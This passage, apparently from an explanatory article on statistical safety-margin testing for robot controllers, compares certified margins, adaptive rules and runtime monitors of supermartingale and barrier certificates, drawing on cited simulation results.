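If the probability of any given disturbance event can change by at most 0.0005 per step, a buffer of 0.10 lasts at most 200 steps from the start of a test, even if the state and action stay the same. If the bound is 0.005, the buffer lasts at most 20 steps. In the simulations with this buffer, every test after the first needed at least 26 steps even without an exceedance, so with the faster drift its certificate had expired before it was issued. The average margin in both simulated environments was 62% of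 the maximum with the slower drift and returned to 100% with the faster drift.

This was very cautious. Trakas and colleagues tried two shortcuts, neither of which has a guarantee. When they used only a quarter of the computed increase in risk, the average margin under the faster drift fell to 83%, and the risk exceeded 30% at some step in only 1.5% of runs. Ignoring the increase altogether raised the share of such runs to 20% in one environment and 12% in the other.

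Slow wear is easier to handle if the engineer knows the fastest it can progress. Suppose the cart's errors are Gaussian and their mean moves by 0.0001 standard deviations per step, the slower rate in the earlier calculation on drift. The probability of any event then changes by at most about 0.00004 per step, so a buffer of 0.10 lasts about 2,500 steps, or two minutes, which leaves time for new tests. But if the bearing wears faster than the engineer assumed, the controller will keep using certificates that should have expired.

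Drift can also invalidate the maximum margin. If wear pushes some losses above 10 mm, a fallback margin of 10 mm is no longer safe. The method tests only smaller margins, so it would withdraw them and return to a fallback that is also too small. The engineer should therefore also check each loss against the maximum margin, since a single larger loss disproves the assumption that losses never exceed it.

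### Navigation in a maze and a corridor

Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze with walls and cones, and in a corridor with eight cones. At each step, a random disturbance moved the robot by up to 1 cm in the maze or 2 cm in the corridor. The maximum margins were the same. The table compares 200 runs per method, with α = 25%, α₀ = 30% and δ = 20%. "Violations" are steps on which the true state did not satisfy the barrier condition. "Over limit" is the share of runs in which the risk of the margin in use exceeded 30% at least once.

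| Choice of margin | Maze: average margin | Maze: violations | Maze: over limit | Corridor: average margin | Corridor: violations | Corridor: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 100% | 0.0% | 0% | 100% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Certified, general risk bound | 97% | 0.1% | 0% | 79% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Certified, bound from obstacle shapes | 52% | 7.4% | 0% | 50% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% | 30% | 15.2% | 100% |
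| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% | 22% | 17.7% | 100% |

Quantile tracking is the adaptive rule that moves the threshold itself after each hit or miss. In the maze, its average margin and violation rate were close to those of the best certified version. But the two adaptive rules aim only to keep the long-run average risk at 30%. The certified versions kept the risk below 30% at every step of every run, although their guarantee allowed failures in 20% of runs.

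The smaller margins saved little time. The best certified version crossed the maze in 51.3 seconds and the corridor in 33.9, compared with 54.4 and 35.9 at the maximum margin. This version needed detailed knowledge of the obstacles and of how disturbances behave. With the general bound, the robot saved almost no time in the maze. Lowering α from 25% to 20% made certification harder but doubled the buffer. This change reduced the average margin from 97% to 82% with the general bound but raised it from 52% to 61% with the detailed one.

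A 30% risk per step also gives only a weak guarantee for a whole journey. Trakas and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe region, but with these settings the bound reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds in the maze. In practice, every certified run with the full buffer reached the goal without a collision, because missing the barrier condition usually means only that the robot approaches an obstacle faster than planned.

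### Monitoring a proof of safety

Some controllers come with a proof that they will reach their target or avoid danger. The proof often consists of a *supermartingale certificate*, a function of the state whose expected value falls by at least a stated amount at each step. An engineer computes this function before deployment, and it is valid only for the dynamics the engineer assumed. (A margin's certificate, by contrast, is the result of a test.) *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the observed steps still support the required decrease. The null hypothesis is the usual one, that the proof still holds.

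The paper's example is a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. Each step takes it 0.01 closer, or 0.01 further away if it slips. The proof assumes a slip probability of 25%, so the distance should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The real route includes a hill where slips are more common. The monitor scores a slip as 0.75 and a forward step as −0.25, so the average score is zero if the proof's assumption is right. It multiplies wealth by 1 + λ × score, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, a slip multiplies wealth by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875. If half of all steps on the hill are slips, wealth reaches 20 after about 32 steps there.

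The robot can still reach its target after an alarm. At a slip probability of 40%, for example, it advances on average and will get there, but more slowly than the proof requires. The bound on false alarms covers any alarm raised before the condition first fails.

To keep wealth from becoming negative, the monitor has to divide by a limit on how far the certificate's value can fall in one step. If the engineer knew only that the distance can't be negative, this limit would start at 10, and steps of 0.01 would hardly affect the wealth.

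Averaging over the whole route can hide a violation in one region, much as left and right errors cancelled in the windy grid world. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing λ from past scores: weighting all steps equally, giving more weight to recent steps, or giving more weight to steps that started near the current state. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in steps (in brackets).

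| System and fault | Steps that violate the condition | Equal weights | Recent steps | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

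Across all 18 settings with these three systems, weighting nearby states led to an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for equal weights. This weighting works only if the system returns to the same region often enough. In the fourth row, the condition failed at every step, but most runs ended without an alarm because the violation was small compared with the noise.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test a similar condition on barrier functions learned from data, resetting the wealth at the start of each episode. In one of their benchmarks, added noise made the barrier function invalid, so it no longer proved the system safe. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none became unsafe.

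Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm with a pretrained control policy, and injected faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without a monitor, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With a monitor that locked the joints when it raised an alarm, the arm left in 19. Only 6% of the faulty runs completed their task with the stop and 7% without it, so stopping the arm prevented few completions here. To react sooner, they used a lower threshold early in each run, which raises the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The monitor raised no alarms in the fault-free runs. In many of the runs where the stop came too late, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

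### Two ways to lack evidence

Suppose the risk of exceeding a margin on the cart must be at most 10%, and each test has an error level of 5%. If the true risk is 20%, a test whose null hypothesis is that the margin is sufficient needs about 67 steps to raise an alarm. If the true risk is 5%, a test with the reverse null hypothesis needs about 179 steps to certify the margin. After 50 steps, both tests will usually still be inconclusive. Until they reach a result, a cart with a dangerous margin keeps driving under the first test, while under the second, a cart that could safely use the smaller margin keeps a larger distance than necessary.

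Both failures occurred in the experiments, the first with the slightly weakened linear controller and the second with the robot under faster drift. At a true risk of exactly 10%, each test has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching its threshold, no matter how much data is collected.

An engineer can use the reversed test to allow a smaller margin and the ordinary test to withdraw it. The ordinary test accumulates evidence that the margin in use has a risk above α₀. It remains valid when the margin changes, because the controller chooses the margin before the loss occurs. With α₀ = 30% and a true risk of 50%, it would raise an alarm after about 34 steps. This approach requires no assumption about the speed of drift, but the robot drives with too small a margin until the alarm. The buffer would have prevented this if its assumptions held.
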